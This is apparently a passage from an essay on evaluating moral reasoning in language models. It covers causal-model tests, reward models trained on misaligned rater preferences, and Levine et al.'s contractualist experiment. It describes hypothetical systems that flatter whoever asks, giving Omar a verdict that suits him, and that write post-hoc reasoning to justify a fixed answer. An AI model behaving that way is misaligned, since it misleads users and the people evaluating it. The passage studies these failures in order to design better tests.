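| Causal model | Acceptable | Wrong | Wrong | Acceptable |

A system that passed the revalued version but failed the version with the changed link would resemble a successor representation, because it would be relying on what fans like this one usually do.

One set of stories isn't enough, because a system that guessed at random would match the full causal pattern in one of every 16 sets on average. Some sets should also start with a wrong act that becomes acceptable, in case the system tends to condemn any complicated story.

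Researchers should also ask the system for each verdict many times and record how often it calls the act wrong. Suppose the figures are 10% for the base version, 45% for the revalued one, 40% for the changed link and 50% for the rewording. Condemnation rises by 35 and 30 points when the causes change, but by 40 points when only the wording changes. Without the rewording, the first two increases could be mistaken for evidence that the system responds to causes. Figures of 10%, 90%, 85% and 12%, in the same order, would be much better evidence of a causal model.

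A system that uses its causal model only to classify the act as poisoning could still produce these figures, so researchers should also vary the risk, as with Ben's button. With a program, they could also use the method of Bush and colleagues. They would look for the internal activity that represents fumes reaching Ruth's flat, edit it, and see whether the verdict changes.

Greene worried mainly that words can't correct people's unconscious models. A language model receives the facts of a case only as words, so changing a link in the case directly tests whether the model's verdict can reflect a correction.

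### Approval from the wrong raters

A system that passes the test could still have learned from misaligned feedback. The test shows whether the system's verdicts change with what happens to Ruth, but the approval it learned from may also depend on other things, such as whether the answer pleases the person asking.

Suppose the raters' choices teach the reward model to give 1 point to a verdict that protects Ruth and 3 points to one that pleases the person asking. The table shows the scores when fan 3 is blowing fumes into her flat:

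| Who asks | Score for "wrong" | Score for "acceptable" |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger with no stake | 1 | 0 |
| Ruth | 4 | 0 |
| Omar | 1 | 3 |

The trained system labels Omar's act wrong when a stranger or Ruth asks, but acceptable when Omar asks. It passes the test if a stranger asks every question. It may represent the fumes correctly every time, even when Omar asks. Better predictions wouldn't help, just as they didn't make Greene's prosecutor any fairer. Researchers could catch this particular fault by adding test questions asked by Omar or Ruth, but they would have to suspect it first.

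Delphi's score of 92.8% couldn't have revealed such a fault, because the test answers came from the same pool of judgments as the training data. Jiang and colleagues report that the crowdworkers were mainly educated, white Americans, and that Delphi's verdicts show pervasive biases and limited cultural awareness. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) adds that all the original datasets came partly or wholly from Reddit, and that much of the material for three of them came from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. The quarrels posted there may not be typical.

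Jiang and colleagues suggest combining such judgments with principles imposed from above, which they compare to Rawls's reflective equilibrium. Principles can correct a bias that the raters share, but people have to write them. *Governing AI through character* argues that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, often builds its own judgments into training through its choice of principles, prompts and labels. A mistake in a principle could affect every verdict it governs. Haas and colleagues add that norms vary between cultures, so a system used globally can't simply treat one group's answers as correct.

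*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes measuring competence by structural conditions instead of by comparison with human judgments. This avoids testing a system against the same opinions it was trained on. But a perfectly coherent system could still give Ruth's health too little weight.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Many current systems write out their reasoning before they answer. Levine and colleagues tested how this affects moral verdicts. The test was part of a proposal based on contractualism, the view that people should act in ways the affected parties would agree to under fair conditions. Since a system can't consult everybody about everything, the researchers propose that it should approximate such an agreement. It could follow a rule in ordinary cases and simulate a negotiation when the case is unusual or the stakes are high.

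One way to score an outcome is to multiply together how much each person gains compared with having no agreement. Suppose a town bans noise after 10 p.m., but all three neighbours are invited to a New Year's party and want it to run later. If a late party gives them gains of 4, 2 and 1, the product is 8. If stopping at ten gives each a gain of 1, the product is 1. Suppose we also subtract 3 for the effort of simulating the negotiation, and nothing for following the rule. Simulation then scores 5, compared with 1 for the rule. If one neighbour gained nothing from the late party, the product for that outcome would be 0, however much the others gained.

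In the main experiment, models judged 240 cases in which an AI agent could break a common rule, for example by opening an unreachable colleague's protected file. In the 120 easy cases, the rule and a simulated negotiation favoured the same answer. In the 120 hard ones, breaking the rule benefited everyone involved, including the person the rule protected.

All the models did almost perfectly on the easy cases. On the hard ones, they were noticeably less accurate when they gave only a verdict. Accuracy was also low when they were told to reason from rules. When told to simulate a negotiation, they answered almost perfectly but wrote the most text. Letting them choose their own method gave results in between. Written reasoning therefore helped when it covered what would happen to people and what they would accept.

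The near-perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers wrote the correct answers themselves and based them on what a simulated negotiation would recommend, so the instructions told the models how to find the expected answer. The models may have done worse when they gave only a verdict because they rely on familiar rules when they answer at once, or just because hard cases need more computation.

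Running the four-version test with and without written reasoning would help separate these possibilities. A system that passed only with reasoning would be like the volunteers in Castro-Rodrigues and Akam's experiment, who had begun to expect what normally came next but didn't use those expectations when choosing. If a system passed both ways, its bare verdicts would be more likely to be model-based.

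Like an explicit model, written reasoning also lets people check and correct the causal claims. If a system writes that fan 3 carries air from the café, a reader who knows about the new ducts can point out the mistake.

But the written steps may not have produced the verdict. Like the people who condemned Julie and Mark and then searched for reasons, a system may produce a justification for an answer it would have given anyway. Researchers can check this by changing one sentence of the reasoning, so that fan 3 leads to the roof, and letting the system continue from there. If it still condemns Omar for poisoning Ruth, the verdict didn't depend on that sentence.

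Even when reasoning controls the verdict, it can serve the wrong values. A system trained to please whoever is asking may describe the fumes accurately to Omar and then argue that Ruth could always open a window. If raters reward convincing explanations, further training may only make that argument more persuasive.
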